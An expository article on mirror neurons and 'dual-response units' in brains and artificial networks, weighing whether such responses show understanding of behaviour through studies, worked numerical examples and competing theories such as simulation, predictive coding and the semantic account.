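# Dual-response units in neural networks and the understanding of behaviour

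## What dual-response units are and what comprehension could mean

Some neurons in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys, a region towards the front of the brain that prepares movements, fire both when the monkey grasps a piece of food and when it keeps still and watches a person do the same. Neuroscientists call these cells mirror neurons, and since the first recordings in 1992 some have taken the double response as a sign that the monkey understands what the person is doing.

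Artificial neural networks, programs built from many simple numerical units whose connections change during training, can have dual-response units. One unit in a robot's policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions from what it senses) might become active both when the robot pushes a block and when its camera shows another robot pushing one. In a language model, a network trained to predict text, some internal signal might be strong both when the model processes a flattering letter and when it produces one. The general question is whether such a response, in a brain or a program, shows that the system understands the behaviour. The answer depends on what responds in both cases and on what would count as understanding.

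### One unit, one feature or a whole population

A dual-response unit is a part of a system that responds both when the system observes a behaviour and when it produces that behaviour. The part can vary widely in size. In a network of n units with activity h = (h₁, …, hₙ) at one moment, a single unit i has a dual response if hᵢ moves away from its resting value in both conditions. A mirror neuron is the biological case of such a unit.

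A feature can also have a dual response. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that stands for something identifiable, such as grasping or flattery. The direction is a list of n weights, v, and the strength of the feature is the weighted sum v·h = v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ. The feature has a dual response if this sum rises in both conditions, which can happen even when the weight is spread over thousands of units and no single unit stands out. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A whole population of units can also have a dual-response pattern. It has one for lifting if its activity during a watched lift resembles its activity during a performed lift more than it resembles its activity during other performed actions.

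A neuron can respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches that action, without coding the action the same way in both cases. Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions*, trained two macaques to lift, twist or shift objects that looked alike, and to watch a human do the same. Of the 240 neurons they recorded, 177 met their criteria for mirror neurons. Only about a fifth of those coded performed and watched actions in the same way, and only part of the time.

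The scales can also disagree with one another, as some invented firing rates show:

| | Performs lift | Performs twist | Performs shift | Watches lift | Watches twist | Watches shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Unit 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Every unit in the table responds most strongly to one action when it is performed and to a different action when it is watched. One way to identify a watched action from a single unit is to find the performed action with the closest rate. With unit 1, a watched lift gives 9, which matches a performed twist, and a watched twist gives 10, which matches a performed lift. Only the shift is identified correctly, and one in three is no better than chance. Units 2 and 3 do no better. Comparing the rates of all three units together identifies every action correctly. For example,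 a watched lift gives the pattern (9, 0, 10). Its distance from the performed lift (10, 0, 9) is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4, while its distances from the performed twist and the performed shift are about 14.1 and 12.7.

The reverse can happen with only two units and two actions. Suppose unit A fires at 6 for a lift and 4 for a twist, whether the animal performs or watches, so a threshold of 5 on unit A separates the actions in both conditions. Unit B fires at 10 for a performed lift and 0 for a performed twist, and these values swap when the animal watches. The performed patterns are then (6, 10) for the lift and (4, 0) for the twist. A watched lift gives (6, 0), which is 10 away from the performed lift and 2 away from the performed twist. The population rule therefore classifies it as a twist, because the large change in unit B outweighs the small, consistent difference in unit A.

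Something like the first case occurs in the human brain. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, recorded from two people with paralysis of all four limbs as they intended hand movements they could not carry out or watched videos of such movements. In one participant's motor cortex, 63 units responded only during intention, 20 only during observation and 7 during both. The population patterns for intending and watching a movement were nevertheless moderately similar for rotation, though barely similar for lifting or sliding. A count of dual-response units can therefore miss an overlap, and it also depends on how large a change in firing the researchers require to count a response.

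### What researchers have meant by "action understanding"

Comprehension is harder to define than dual-response units because neuroscientists have used the phrase "action understanding" for several abilities. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, finds three in the literature: perceiving an action, identifying its goal, and working out the actor's intention in a particular context. Lingnau and Downing (2024), in *Action Understanding*, give a longer list of definitions. One from 1996 requires the observer to recognise an action, tell it from similar ones and use the information to act appropriately. Another, from 2001, defines understanding as mapping a seen action onto the observer's own motor representation of it. Because the 2001 definition includes the mechanism, an observer with the right motor activity understands the action by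 definition.

The narrow definitions of understanding require very little. Steinhorst and Funke (2014), in *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding*, point out that under the usual neuroscientific usage, a person understands a friend's movement if she can say that the friend is grasping an apple, can tell this from other movements and can plan accordingly. Most people would call that recognition. A neuron that fires for grasping but not for tearing is decent evidence of such recognition, but it is no evidence that the animal knows why the person wants the apple.

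### Four grades of comprehension

Four grades cover most of these uses. One example can test all four, in which somebody lifts a cup from a table either to drink from it or to clear the table.

The lowest grade of comprehension is telling the behaviour apart from others. The observer watches a cup being lifted, then picks the clip that shows the same action from several new ones. The new clips should vary the viewpoint, the hand and the cup, and the wrong answers should include close look-alikes such as sliding or tilting the cup. Lingnau and Downing stress that an observer must both group examples that look very different and exclude others that look nearly the same, as carving and chopping food sometimes do. An observer can pass this test without knowing what lifting a cup achieves.

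Identifying the goal means knowing the immediate outcome the movement aims at, here having the cup in hand. A suitable test is to show a clip in which a cup and a jug are both within reach, stop it before the fingers arrive, and have the observer say which object the hand is going for. The test is stricter if it also includes clips of the person picking up the cup with tongs and miming the grasp beside the cup. Using tongs changes the movement but not the goal, so an observer that follows the goal will treat it as equivalent to the ordinary grasp. The same observer will treat the mime as different, because the movement no longer aims at having the cup.

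The third grade is inferring the intention behind the action, such as why a person picks up a cup. *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues, 2005) showed 23 volunteers the same grasps of a cup at a table laid for tea and at a table after tea. All the volunteers interpreted the first as intending to drink and the second as clearing up. This is a little too easy as a behavioural test, since an observer could give both answers by looking only at the table and ignoring the hand. A better version would add scenes in which the state of the table suggests the wrong intention, such as a used table where the person has just refilled the cup.

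The word "intention" can also refer to either immediate or longer-range aims. *The Neural Bases of Social Intention Understanding* distinguishes taking a cookie in order to eat it from longer-range intentions, such as eating it because one will skip dinner to finish a paper. A claim that some brain region codes intentions may be true of immediate intentions but false of longer-range ones.

The highest grade of comprehension is using a concept of the behaviour to make new inferences. For example, an observer told that the cup is empty should infer that somebody who wanted to drink will put it down or look for the teapot, while somebody clearing the table will carry on as before. The tester could also remove the cup and ask what else a person who is clearing up will do with a plate, a tray and an open dishwasher. The answers have to follow from knowing what drinking and clearing up are, and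 the tester has to make sure that the observer has not met these exact cases before. Lingnau and Downing describe this ability in people, who can predict from an observed action how the actor would behave in new situations, even far in the future.

The grades often build on each other, which complicates the experiments. Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, argue that an observer may have to identify an action before identifying its intention, so any damage to the simpler ability would impair the other too. To match their tests of the two abilities, they showed volunteers a still picture of a hand with a short phrase and asked whether the two fitted. The phrase named either the action ("to turn") or the intention ("to open"). They used the same picture in both cases and matched the phrases for length, word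 frequency and abstractness.

### The sensorimotor and semantic accounts

On the sensorimotor account, an observer understands an action by activating its own motor representation of that action. For example, seeing a hand lift a cup triggers the activity the observer would use to lift one. Later versions, which Steinhorst and Funke trace, hold that the observer matches goals instead of movements, and then limit understanding "from the inside" to actions the observer can perform.

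On the semantic account, understanding rests on concepts such as what cups are for, what people do after a meal and what this guest likes. These concepts do not depend on motor representations, although motor activity may accompany the understanding or follow from it. An observer who had the concepts but no arms would therefore still understand everything essential.

Both accounts predict dual-response units, so finding such units does not show which account is correct. The accounts may also apply to different situations. *What Are They Up To?* contrasts a simulation account, which emphasises the details of the movement, with an inferential account, which emphasises prior knowledge of the context. Its experiment found that the two kinds of information interact, and that the interaction varies with the type of intention.

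### Ways of examining a dual response

Congruence is the degree to which a unit prefers the same action in observation and in execution. A strictly congruent neuron responds to the same grip in both conditions, while a broadly congruent one responds to related acts, such as a precision grip in execution and any kind of grasp in observation. Gallese and colleagues reported in 1996 that 31.5% of their mirror neurons were strictly congruent and 60.9% were broadly congruent. Pomper and colleagues object that these counts rested on a yes-or-no judgement of whether a neuron responded at all, which ignores differences in firing rate between the actions. Unit 1 in the table above would pass the yes-or-no test for lifting and twisting, but its code for performing these actions cannot be used to distinguish a watched lift from a watched twist.

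Cross-decoding is a more demanding check. A researcher fits a decoder, a rule that infers the action from neural activity, on one condition (acting or watching) and applies it unchanged to the other. Kirtay, Papadourakis and colleagues (2015), in *Neural representation in F5*, set this up in both directions for 68 neurons from one macaque and treated the success rate as a measure of how far the two representations are equivalent. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 macaque premotor neurons and found that population patterns overlapped only partly between the two conditions, but enough for reliable classification across them. A decoder can therefore transfer above chance even when the code differs a good deal between acting and watching. Transfer can also come from anything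 else the two conditions share. If the monkey always grasps a ring with one grip and a cube with another, the decoder may be distinguishing the objects rather than the grips. Pomper and colleagues made all their objects look the same for this reason.

A more permissive comparison measures representation alignment, which is how closely some mapping can bring together matching items from two sets of activations. A good fit is weaker evidence when the mapping has more freedom. In the example with units A and B, replacing B with 10 − B turns every watched pattern into the corresponding performed one, so the alignment is perfect even though plain cross-decoding fails completely.

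Ablation and steering change activity, whereas the methods above only describe it. To ablate a unit, the researcher fixes its output at zero or at its average and looks at which abilities get worse. To ablate a feature, the researcher subtracts its component from the activity h, giving h′ = h − (v·h)v, where v is the feature's direction scaled to length one. Steering adds the direction instead, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If steering makes a language model produce more flattery, the feature influences production. Testing comprehension requires steering the model while it judges a letter someone else wrote and checking whether its judgement changes.

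In people, the nearest thing to ablation is transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses through the skull briefly disturb the tissue beneath. The pulses affect both dual-response neurons and their neighbours. Catmur notes that the effect of pulses over a motor region might also spread to sensory regions through learned links between the two, and so impair perception. Ablating a unit in an artificial network raises the same worry, because every later layer receives altered input.

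### Dissociations

If comprehending a behaviour depends on the means of producing it, the two abilities should fail together. In a single dissociation, one ability is impaired or absent while another is spared. In a double dissociation, one case shows the first ability lost and the second spared, and another case shows the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* cites the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area in the frontal lobe impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs speech comprehension.

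A single dissociation can arise just because one task is harder. For example, one shared resource, at 100 in a healthy person, might support both performing a gesture and naming it when someone else performs it. If performing needs at least 70 and naming at least 40, an injury that reduces the resource to 50 leaves the patient able to name gestures but not perform them. Comprehension then seems to have separate machinery, although both tasks use the same resource. The test format can mislead in the same way, because someone choosing between two labels gets about half right by guessing, but nobody performs half of all gestures correctly by luck.

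Real experiments can have the same problem. Thompson and colleagues compared questions about hands with control questions about household appliances. Volunteers got 78.5% of the hand questions right and 84.7% of the appliance questions. If stimulation disturbs the hand questions more, part of the reason may be that they were already harder. Accuracy on the action and intention questions about the same hands differed by at most about three percentage points, so that comparison is much less likely to be distorted by difficulty.

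Damage to the shared resource in the example, however severe, could not produce a patient who performs the gesture but cannot name it. A double dissociation is strong evidence because it rules out a single common source, as *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves. Let A and B be scores on two tests, and assume that both depend on a single source q and never fall when q rises. If A is higher in case 1 than in case 2, then q must also be higher in case 1, so B cannot be lower there. If A falls between two cases while B rises, the two scores therefore cannot both depend on q alone.

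A double dissociation does not prove that a system has two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations emerged in distributed systems, including artificial networks, that had no separable, strongly modular components. Two tasks can share most of a network but depend on its parts to different degrees. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* reports the broader objection that dissociations are neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for separate processes. Patients also differ in other ways that complicate comparisons between them. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, lists age, education, and the size and cause of the lesion among the factors to control. Artificial networks have an advantage here because a researcher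 can ablate one part, restore it, and then ablate another part of the same network.

### Cause, effect or by-product

A dual response could help cause comprehension, result from it, or be a by-product of something else, such as learning. Recordings alone cannot show which is true because, as Lingnau and Downing note, they are correlational. The experimenter also has to measure comprehension with a separate test. Otherwise, as Steinhorst and Funke object, the neural activity is used as evidence of the comprehension it is supposed to explain.

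If the dual response is a cause of comprehension, silencing the units should lower scores on a comprehension test, and silencing a similar number of other units should lower them less. It also matters which grade of comprehension is being tested. Catmur discusses a stimulation experiment by Michael and colleagues, who gave people a simple task of matching an action, a harder one that added the action's goal object, and a third that also required choosing the object suited to the context. Disturbing premotor cortex impaired all three, with no significant differences between them. Catmur concludes that the region contributes to perceiving actions, the one thing all three tasks require. The reply, *Unconvincing statistical and functional inferences*, accepts that the region probably does something fairly low-level, but argues that a low-level process can still contribute to judgements about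 goals. Both positions allow a causal role, but showing a role in inferring intentions specifically would require a larger loss than the loss in identifying actions can explain.

If the dual response is an effect of comprehension, silencing the units should not change the observer's answers, but changing what the observer believes should change the response. An experimenter could show the same clip of a hand lifting a cup twice, once after saying that the guest is thirsty and once after saying that she is clearing up. It would support the view that comprehension causes the response if the response differed between the two viewings and started only after the observer had worked out what was going on.

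The double response could be a by-product of learning. For example, a monkey sees its own hand whenever it grasps, so the sight of a grasping hand becomes linked to the motor activity. If so, the response should persist in observers that fail the comprehension tests. It should also change when training pairs seeing one movement with performing another, while the observer's answers about the movements stay the same. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons may develop through association and afterwards contribute to understanding. A learned origin therefore favours the by-product relation only if silencing the units also leaves comprehension unharmed.

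## Arguments for and against inferring comprehension from a dual response

The usual argument for treating a dual response as a sign of comprehension comes from simulation theory, a view in the philosophy of mind that people work out what others think and want by using their own minds as models. To predict a chess opponent's next move, a player pretends to have the opponent's preferences, makes a decision based on them, and attributes that decision to the opponent instead of acting on it. The main rival, theory theory, holds that people apply general rules about how beliefs and desires lead to decisions, much as a physicist uses laws about unseen electrons to explain instrument readings.

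People's answers to everyday questions rarely show which of the two theories is right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers who reached the airport 30 minutes late. One traveller's flight had left on time, while the other's had left only five minutes before they arrived. When asked who was more upset, 96% of volunteers chose the one who had missed his flight by five minutes. The volunteers might have imagined themselves in each position, or they might have applied a rule that near misses hurt more.

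### The simulation argument

In 1998 the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that mirror neurons favour simulation theory. If people understand others by simulating them, something that happens in the actor should also happen in the observer, and theory theory gives no reason to expect this. In its simplest form, the argument from mirror neurons to understanding runs as follows:

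1. Watching an action activates the motor plan that the observer would use to perform it.
2. The observer knows what that plan is for, because she has used it herself.
3. So the observer grasps the goal of the action she is watching.

The conclusion follows only if the actor makes the movement for the same purpose as the observer would. Suppose a woman sees a hand close around a cup, and this activates her own plan for grasping cups. She knows the plan puts a cup in her hand, so she can identify the immediate goal. But if she only ever picks up cups to drink, the same plan will mislead her about why someone clearing the table picks one up.

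As Steinhorst and Funke recount, people understand that a dog is barking even though the sight does not activate the motor areas in question, so understanding cannot always require a matching motor plan. In 2010 Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia therefore narrowed the argument. They separated labelling an action by sight from understanding it "from the inside", which draws on the observer's own ability to perform it. They held that somebody who has never played the saxophone can recognise saxophone playing, but only a player really understands what it means. In 2016 they also argued that motor processes contribute to understanding intentions. They proposed that the brain links motor acts into chains, such as grasping and then eating, so that activating the right chain at the grasp would let the observer predict the next act.

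The claim about understanding from the inside is easier to defend than the original claim, but much narrower. A dual response would no longer be needed to recognise an action, only to understand whatever performers understand and other observers do not. For example, a saxophonist might notice a wrong fingering that a listener misses, which an experimenter could test. Steinhorst and Funke object that nobody had tested the supposed difference between the two kinds of understanding.

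### Circularity

Steinhorst and Funke also object that researchers who recorded mirror neurons in monkeys counted the neurons' activity as understanding, so no result could have shown the activity without the understanding. Similarly, a researcher who defined hunger as a high level of some hormone could not then discover that the hormone causes hunger. The phrase "from the inside" makes the problem worse because it includes motor activity in the definition of the understanding.

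Defenders can reply that they made a prediction that could have failed. If mirror neurons contribute to understanding, their activity should follow the meaning of an action and not just its appearance. Rizzolatti and Craighero argued in 2004 that it does, because some of the neurons respond to the sound of an action alone or to a grasp that ends behind a screen. Hickok, in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009), answers that simpler processes would give the same results. A monkey could have learned to associate the crack of a peanut shell with the act of breaking one, and it could remember the food behind the screen.

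A direct test would be to disable the mirror neurons and see whether understanding suffers. Rizzolatti and Craighero considered this unworkable in monkeys. The mirror system spans both halves of the brain and several regions, other mechanisms can also recognise actions, and destroying the whole system would cause wider problems that would make the result hard to interpret. Hickok replies that researchers had already impaired monkeys' grasping by disrupting the premotor area where mirror neurons were first found. If the same motor machinery supports understanding, the monkeys' understanding should have suffered to a similar degree.

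The circularity objection is sound against studies that measure only neurons, but it leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Steinhorst and Funke go too far when they add that nobody could ever compare monkeys' understanding with people's, on the grounds that monkeys cannot answer questions. In the same paper, they accept rhesus monkeys' correct responses to throwing as evidence that the monkeys understand it, even though these monkeys cannot throw. A separate test of comprehension would measure behaviour of this kind.

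### One movement, many intentions

In 2005 Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod raised a problem that better measurement cannot solve. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* summarises it: a mirror system driven only by what the observer sees cannot reliably infer an intention if two different intentions would produce the same action. *Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of someone in the street raising a hand, either to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. If the movements are identical, they activate the same motor plan, so any rule that infers intention from the plan must give the same answer in both cases.

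The usual reply is that the movements are rarely identical. Soriano and colleagues (2018) and Patri and colleagues (2020) provide evidence that the way people move carries information about what they intend to do next. The observer's motor system could use these small differences to select the most probable chain of acts. According to Csibra (2007), in *Action mirroring and action understanding*, Jeannerod thought that slight differences in the movements might explain why some mirror neurons in a well-known experiment distinguished grasping to eat from grasping to place.

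How far this reply succeeds depends on how much the movements differ and on what the context already suggests. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(goal | movement) = p(movement | goal) × p(goal) / p(movement)

Here p(goal) is how probable the goal was before the movement began, and p(movement | goal) is how often somebody with that goal would move in that way. With only two possible goals, it is simpler to work with odds:

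odds after the movement = odds before × p(movement | drink) / p(movement | clear)

Suppose somebody reaches for a cup either to drink from it or to clear it away. In this invented example, people put their fingers through the handle 60% of the time when they want to drink and 3% of the time when they are clearing up, a ratio of 20. They hold the cup around its side 15% and 10% of the time, a ratio of 1.5, and near its base 10% of the time in both cases, a ratio of 1. The table gives the resulting probability that the person wants to drink:

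| Grip | Table laid for tea (80% likely to drink beforehand) | No context (50%) | Table after tea (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the handle | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| Around the side | 86% | 60% | 27% |
| Near the base | 80% | 50% | 20% |

For example, before the movement the odds of drinking at the used table are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A grip through the handle raises them to 0.25 × 20 = 5, which is a probability of 5/6, or 83%. The observer should then expect drinking, even though the context suggests clearing up. A grip around the side raises the odds to only 0.375, so the observer should still expect clearing up. A grip near the base leaves the odds at 0.25, so the observer can rely only on the context.

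The reply to Jacob and Jeannerod therefore works for movements like the grip through the handle, but not for experiments that keep the movement the same and change the scene. It also shows only that the information is in the movement, where a purely visual system could use it too. Somebody who had watched hundreds of tea parties could learn how often each grip goes with drinking without ever having held a cup.

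### Which comes first, the goal or the motor response

Csibra argues that the simulation argument has the order of events backwards. He proposes that the observer first interprets the action and identifies its goal outside the motor system, and that her motor system then reconstructs how she would achieve that goal. In direct matching, the account he criticises, the motor system first copies an uninterpreted movement, and the copy then reveals the goal.

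Csibra compares this with two ways of learning from others. Somebody who sees a friend lick an envelope to seal it might later lick one too, or might realise that the glue needs moisture and use a wet sponge. The person with the sponge copies the goal but uses a different means. He argues that all copying works like this at some level of detail. Eating an apple includes bringing it to the mouth, which includes grasping it, which includes a particular grip, and nobody reproduces every joint angle. Before the motor system can copy an action, the visual system must pick out its relevant parts and ignore others, such as what the idle hand is doing.

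Several findings from neuron recordings fit better with the idea that interpretation comes before mirroring. Mirror neurons did not respond when an experimenter mimed a grasp with no object there, although the hand moved in much the same way as in a real grasp. After the monkeys had spent a long time watching people pick up food with sticks, some neurons that were active when the monkeys grasped by hand also responded to the stick actions, which the monkeys had never learned to perform. If the neurons directly copied observed movements, they should have responded to the mimed grasp but not to the stick actions. A system that starts from the goal of getting food could produce both results. *Mirror neurons and action understanding* also argues that mirror activity comes at the end of action interpretation, and adds that the neurons match observed actions too loosely to simulate them effectively.

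This creates a dilemma for direct matching that is hard to resolve. Motor activity shows less about whether the observer has understood the goal when it copies the movement more closely. But if it follows the goal more closely instead, there is less reason to think that copying the movement produced the understanding.

Csibra also has to explain how an observer could identify a goal without motor simulation. He suggests that she can estimate p(action | goal) in three ways. She can learn from experience which outcomes usually follow which actions, she can simulate what she would do herself, or she can assume that others act efficiently and judge how well the action serves the goal. Only simulation uses the observer's motor system, and it works only when the actor's body is similar enough to hers.

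There is evidence that infants use efficiency to interpret actions. Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation of a circle that repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another circle. They then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it went straight across, which suggests that the jump surprised them more, even though they had seen that movement before. Infants who had first watched the circle jump when nothing was in its way did not show this difference. It is hard to see what motor plan an infant could have used to simulate a jumping circle.

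If Csibra is right, a dual response could still be evidence of comprehension, as a fever is evidence of the infection that causes it. But the inference would hold only if the response rarely occurred without comprehension, and a learned association might also produce it. The simulation argument would still fail to explain comprehension, because the observer would know the goal before the motor response began. Csibra thinks the response mainly helps the observer predict how the action will continue and coordinate her own movements with it.

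Gallese and Goldman's version partly avoids this objection. They allowed that an observer might guess a goal, simulate having it, and check whether the simulation leads to the action she saw. The motor system would then test the guess instead of producing it. But the observer would still need another source for her guesses, so the motor plan cannot explain understanding by itself.

### Predictive coding

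James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith developed this guess-and-check idea into a more precise model in 2007. In predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. For observed actions, *Learning to understand others' actions* describes a hierarchy of intentions, then immediate goals, then movements. The process works as follows:

1. The context suggests an intention. A taxi is approaching, so the person with a raised hand probably wants to hail it.
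2. The intention predicts an immediate goal, which is to be seen by the driver.
3. The goal predicts a movement, in which the arm goes up and stays there.
4. The observer compares the prediction with what she sees. If the hand darts sideways instead, there is a large prediction error.
5. The error goes back up the hierarchy and changes the supposed goal and intention until the remaining error is as small as possible. Swatting a wasp now fits better.

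A simplified calculation shows how the comparison changes the guess. Suppose an observer expects somebody to drink, which would take a cup to about 30 cm above the table. Clearing it onto a tray would take it to only about 10 cm. The early movement suggests a final height of 10 cm. Let m be the observer's estimate of the final height, and let the variances 100 and 25 describe how uncertain the context and the movement are. The best estimate minimises the total squared error, with each part divided by its variance:

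(m − 30)² / 100 + (m − 10)² / 25

The observer starts at m = 30, where the context produces no error but the movement is 20 cm lower than predicted. She lowers m to 14 cm, where the upward pull of the context, (30 − 14)/100 = 0.16, equals the downward pull of the movement, (14 − 10)/25 = 0.16. The estimate is now much closer to the tray, so she revises the goal from drinking to clearing up. If poor light raised the variance of the movement to 400, the best estimate would be 26 cm, and she would keep her original guess.

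*Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* explains mirror neurons as part of a single model that the brain uses for both its own actions and other people's. When a person acts, the model uses her intention to predict the sensations that her movement should cause. When she watches somebody else act, her brain runs the model in reverse to infer the intention that best explains what she sees. One would expect a dual response if the brain uses the same model in both cases.

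This raises the question of why people do not copy everything they see. *Reflections on agranular architecture* answers that the model also predicts how the moving limb should feel, and that the brain gives errors in this prediction a high weight during action and a low weight during observation. A high weight makes the body move so that the prediction comes true, while a low weight lets the limb stay still.

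*What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* presents predictive coding as a solution to the one-to-many problem. This works in principle, because context can separate two intentions that produce the same movement. But it gives up the idea that a copied movement is enough for understanding. When the movements are identical, the correct answer comes entirely from the expectation that the context provides. The mathematics also does not require the predictions to come from the motor system. A visual system that had learned how hands usually move could run the same steps, so only an experiment can show whether the motor system's contribution matters.

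### Whether a learned origin rules out understanding

Cecilia Heyes explains mirror neurons by associative learning, the process by which a dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell. Before learning, cells that respond to the sight of an action have weak and unsystematic connections to cells that produce actions. A monkey strengthens the matching connections when it sees its own hand grasping. People can learn the same kind of link for actions they cannot see themselves perform, such as smiling, by looking in a mirror or watching their parents imitate them. Cook and colleagues defended this account in 2014, though researchers still disagree about how far inherited tendencies guide the learning.

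The account also requires one event to predict the other. Someone who happens to scratch his ear when a colleague sneezes will not normally come to associate the two, because sneezes do not predict ear-scratching. Most people's experience links performing an action mainly with seeing the same action, which would explain why most of the resulting responses match.

If the links are learned, different training should change them. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested this in 2007 by having people move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Before the training, watching an index finger move made the muscle of the observer's own index finger easier to activate. Afterwards, it had this effect on the little finger's muscle. *Reaction Time "Mismatch Costs" Change with the Likelihood of Stimulus–Response Compatibility* describes a similar effect on speed. People usually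 respond faster when their action matches the one they see, but training can reduce or even reverse this advantage.

Hickok uses the finger experiment against the sensorimotor account. The training reversed the participants' motor responses, but they presumably did not start mistaking index fingers for little fingers. If so, they cannot have been relying on the motor response to tell which finger they were looking at. *Learning to understand others' actions*, a reply co-written by Heyes, points out that this argument depends on an assumption, because nobody had tested how the training affected understanding. Any effect might also be too small to notice in such an easy task. A better test would use brief or blurred clips, in which a misleading motor response would be more likely to cause mistakes.

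A learned link can still contribute to understanding, as the reply also argues. Readers, for example, use learned links between letters and sounds to understand words, although no such link evolved for reading. A learned origin does weaken one argument for comprehension, which is that such a neat match between seeing and doing must have evolved for some important purpose, but it gives no reason to think the match is useless.

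### The semantic account

Hickok's main argument for the semantic account is that motor plans contain the wrong information. The same movement of tipping a bottle over a glass might be pouring, filling the glass, emptying the bottle, spilling, or disobeying an order not to pour. Conversely, a person can fill a glass from a jug or a tap, leave it out in the rain, or ask somebody else to fill it. All of these can result in a full glass, so no particular movement corresponds to that outcome.

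Defenders of the sensorimotor account often reply that mirror neurons represent goals rather than particular movements. Hickok thinks this reply gives up the account. If the neurons represent a goal that many different movements could achieve, he argues, then motor representations do not provide the understanding. This does not quite follow, since a motor system could contain more general plans, such as "take hold of it", which might cover grasping with the hand or the mouth. It would be much harder to find a motor plan that covers both pouring from a jug and giving somebody an order.

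A comparison with objects further supports the semantic account. The same premotor area contains neurons that respond when a monkey sees something it could grasp. Researchers generally think that other regions identify the object and that these neurons help the monkey choose a grip. Hickok asks why neurons that respond to actions should be interpreted differently. He suggests that part of the temporal lobe, where cells respond to many kinds of observed action, may interpret the action and then pass the result to the motor system. Some defenders of mirror neurons reply that these visual areas respond to moving bodies without representing goals, in which case the action's meaning would have to be worked out elsewhere.

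Mahon and Caramazza, whose 2008 paper Hickok summarises, offer two explanations for the motor activity. One is simple conditioning. If a puff of air to the eye always follows a tone, people soon blink when they hear the tone, but nobody thinks the blink is how they understand it. The other is that people's abstract concepts are enough for recognising an action, and motor knowledge can add detail to them. Somebody who has never touched a saxophone can recognise a person playing a full-sized one, a toy or an imaginary one. An experienced player may also notice that the person is holding the instrument badly.

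This second explanation comes close to what Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia call understanding from the inside. Both sides agree that performers may notice things that other observers miss, but they disagree about whether this extra knowledge constitutes real understanding or adds to an understanding that is already complete. Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "understanding". Experiments can settle the other part, which is what abilities people lose when they can no longer use their motor representations. The most direct evidence comes from patients with brain damage.

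The semantic account is also incomplete, because it bases understanding on concepts but includes little about how an observer gets from seeing a moving hand to the concept of clearing a table. Predictive coding is more specific about these steps. The two are compatible if the concepts supply the predictions and the motor system only sometimes helps to check them. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, a review of publications from 1996 to 2024, credits criticism such as Hickok's with making researchers more cautious about what mirror neurons do.

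### What carries over to artificial networks

Observing an action can activate the machinery for performing it in an artificial network, and researchers can check this by reading the activity of every unit. In some networks, though, the design almost guarantees some overlap between the two. A language model, for example, uses the same connections to process text from a user and text it has just written. An overlap is more informative in a robot that could have learned to recognise and perform actions with separate parts of its network.

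The claim that the observer knows the plan's purpose is harder to apply to robots. People usually lift a cup for a reason they can state. A robot's policy trained only to copy recorded movements might turn camera images into motor commands without representing any outcome. Activating part of that policy would then provide a movement but no goal. A policy that predicts the results of several movements and chooses the one that reaches a given target is a better candidate. Such a policy should find another way to reach the cup if somebody blocks the usual path. Researchers could then check whether the signal for the target also appears when the robot watches somebody else reach for a cup.

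Even that signal would not show that the network understands another agent's goal, because the network must also attribute the goal to that agent. A chess player who simulates her opponent does not confuse the opponent's move with her own, but a unit that responds to grasping in both conditions may carry no information about who is grasping. The robot might just be preparing to grasp the cup itself. The argument also assumes that the two agents have similar bodies, which is doubtful when a robot with wheels and a suction cup watches a human hand.

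Most of the objections apply to artificial networks as they do to brains. It would be circular to label a unit "understands flattery" because it is active when a language model reads and writes flattering text. The one-to-many problem also remains, since two intentions that produce identical text or movements give any observer the same evidence. Csibra's question about order is easier to investigate in networks than in brains, because a researcher can remove the dual-response units and see whether the network still identifies the goal.

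The objection from learning is much weaker for trained networks. Training shapes nearly every useful response in them, including any that support comprehension. If a learned origin ruled out understanding, no trained network could understand anything. The semantic account, however, applies directly, because a network could learn what clearing a table involves without being able to move a cup. The absence of dual-response units would therefore not show that a network fails to understand a behaviour.

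## Recordings from neurons in monkeys and people

To record from a neuron, researchers lower a fine electrode into the brain and count the cell's brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues found the first mirror neurons in 1992 while recording from area F5, a part of the macaque's ventral premotor cortex. Until then, researchers had linked neurons in this area only to control of the monkey's own actions.

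In 1996 Gallese and colleagues surveyed more neurons and gave mirror neurons their name. According to Pomper and colleagues, the 31.5% of mirror neurons that were strictly congruent amounted to 29 of the 531 F5 neurons in the survey. That implies about 92 mirror neurons, or one in six of the neurons studied. One could therefore summarize the same data by saying that nearly all mirror neurons match at least broadly, or that about one F5 neuron in twenty matches strictly.

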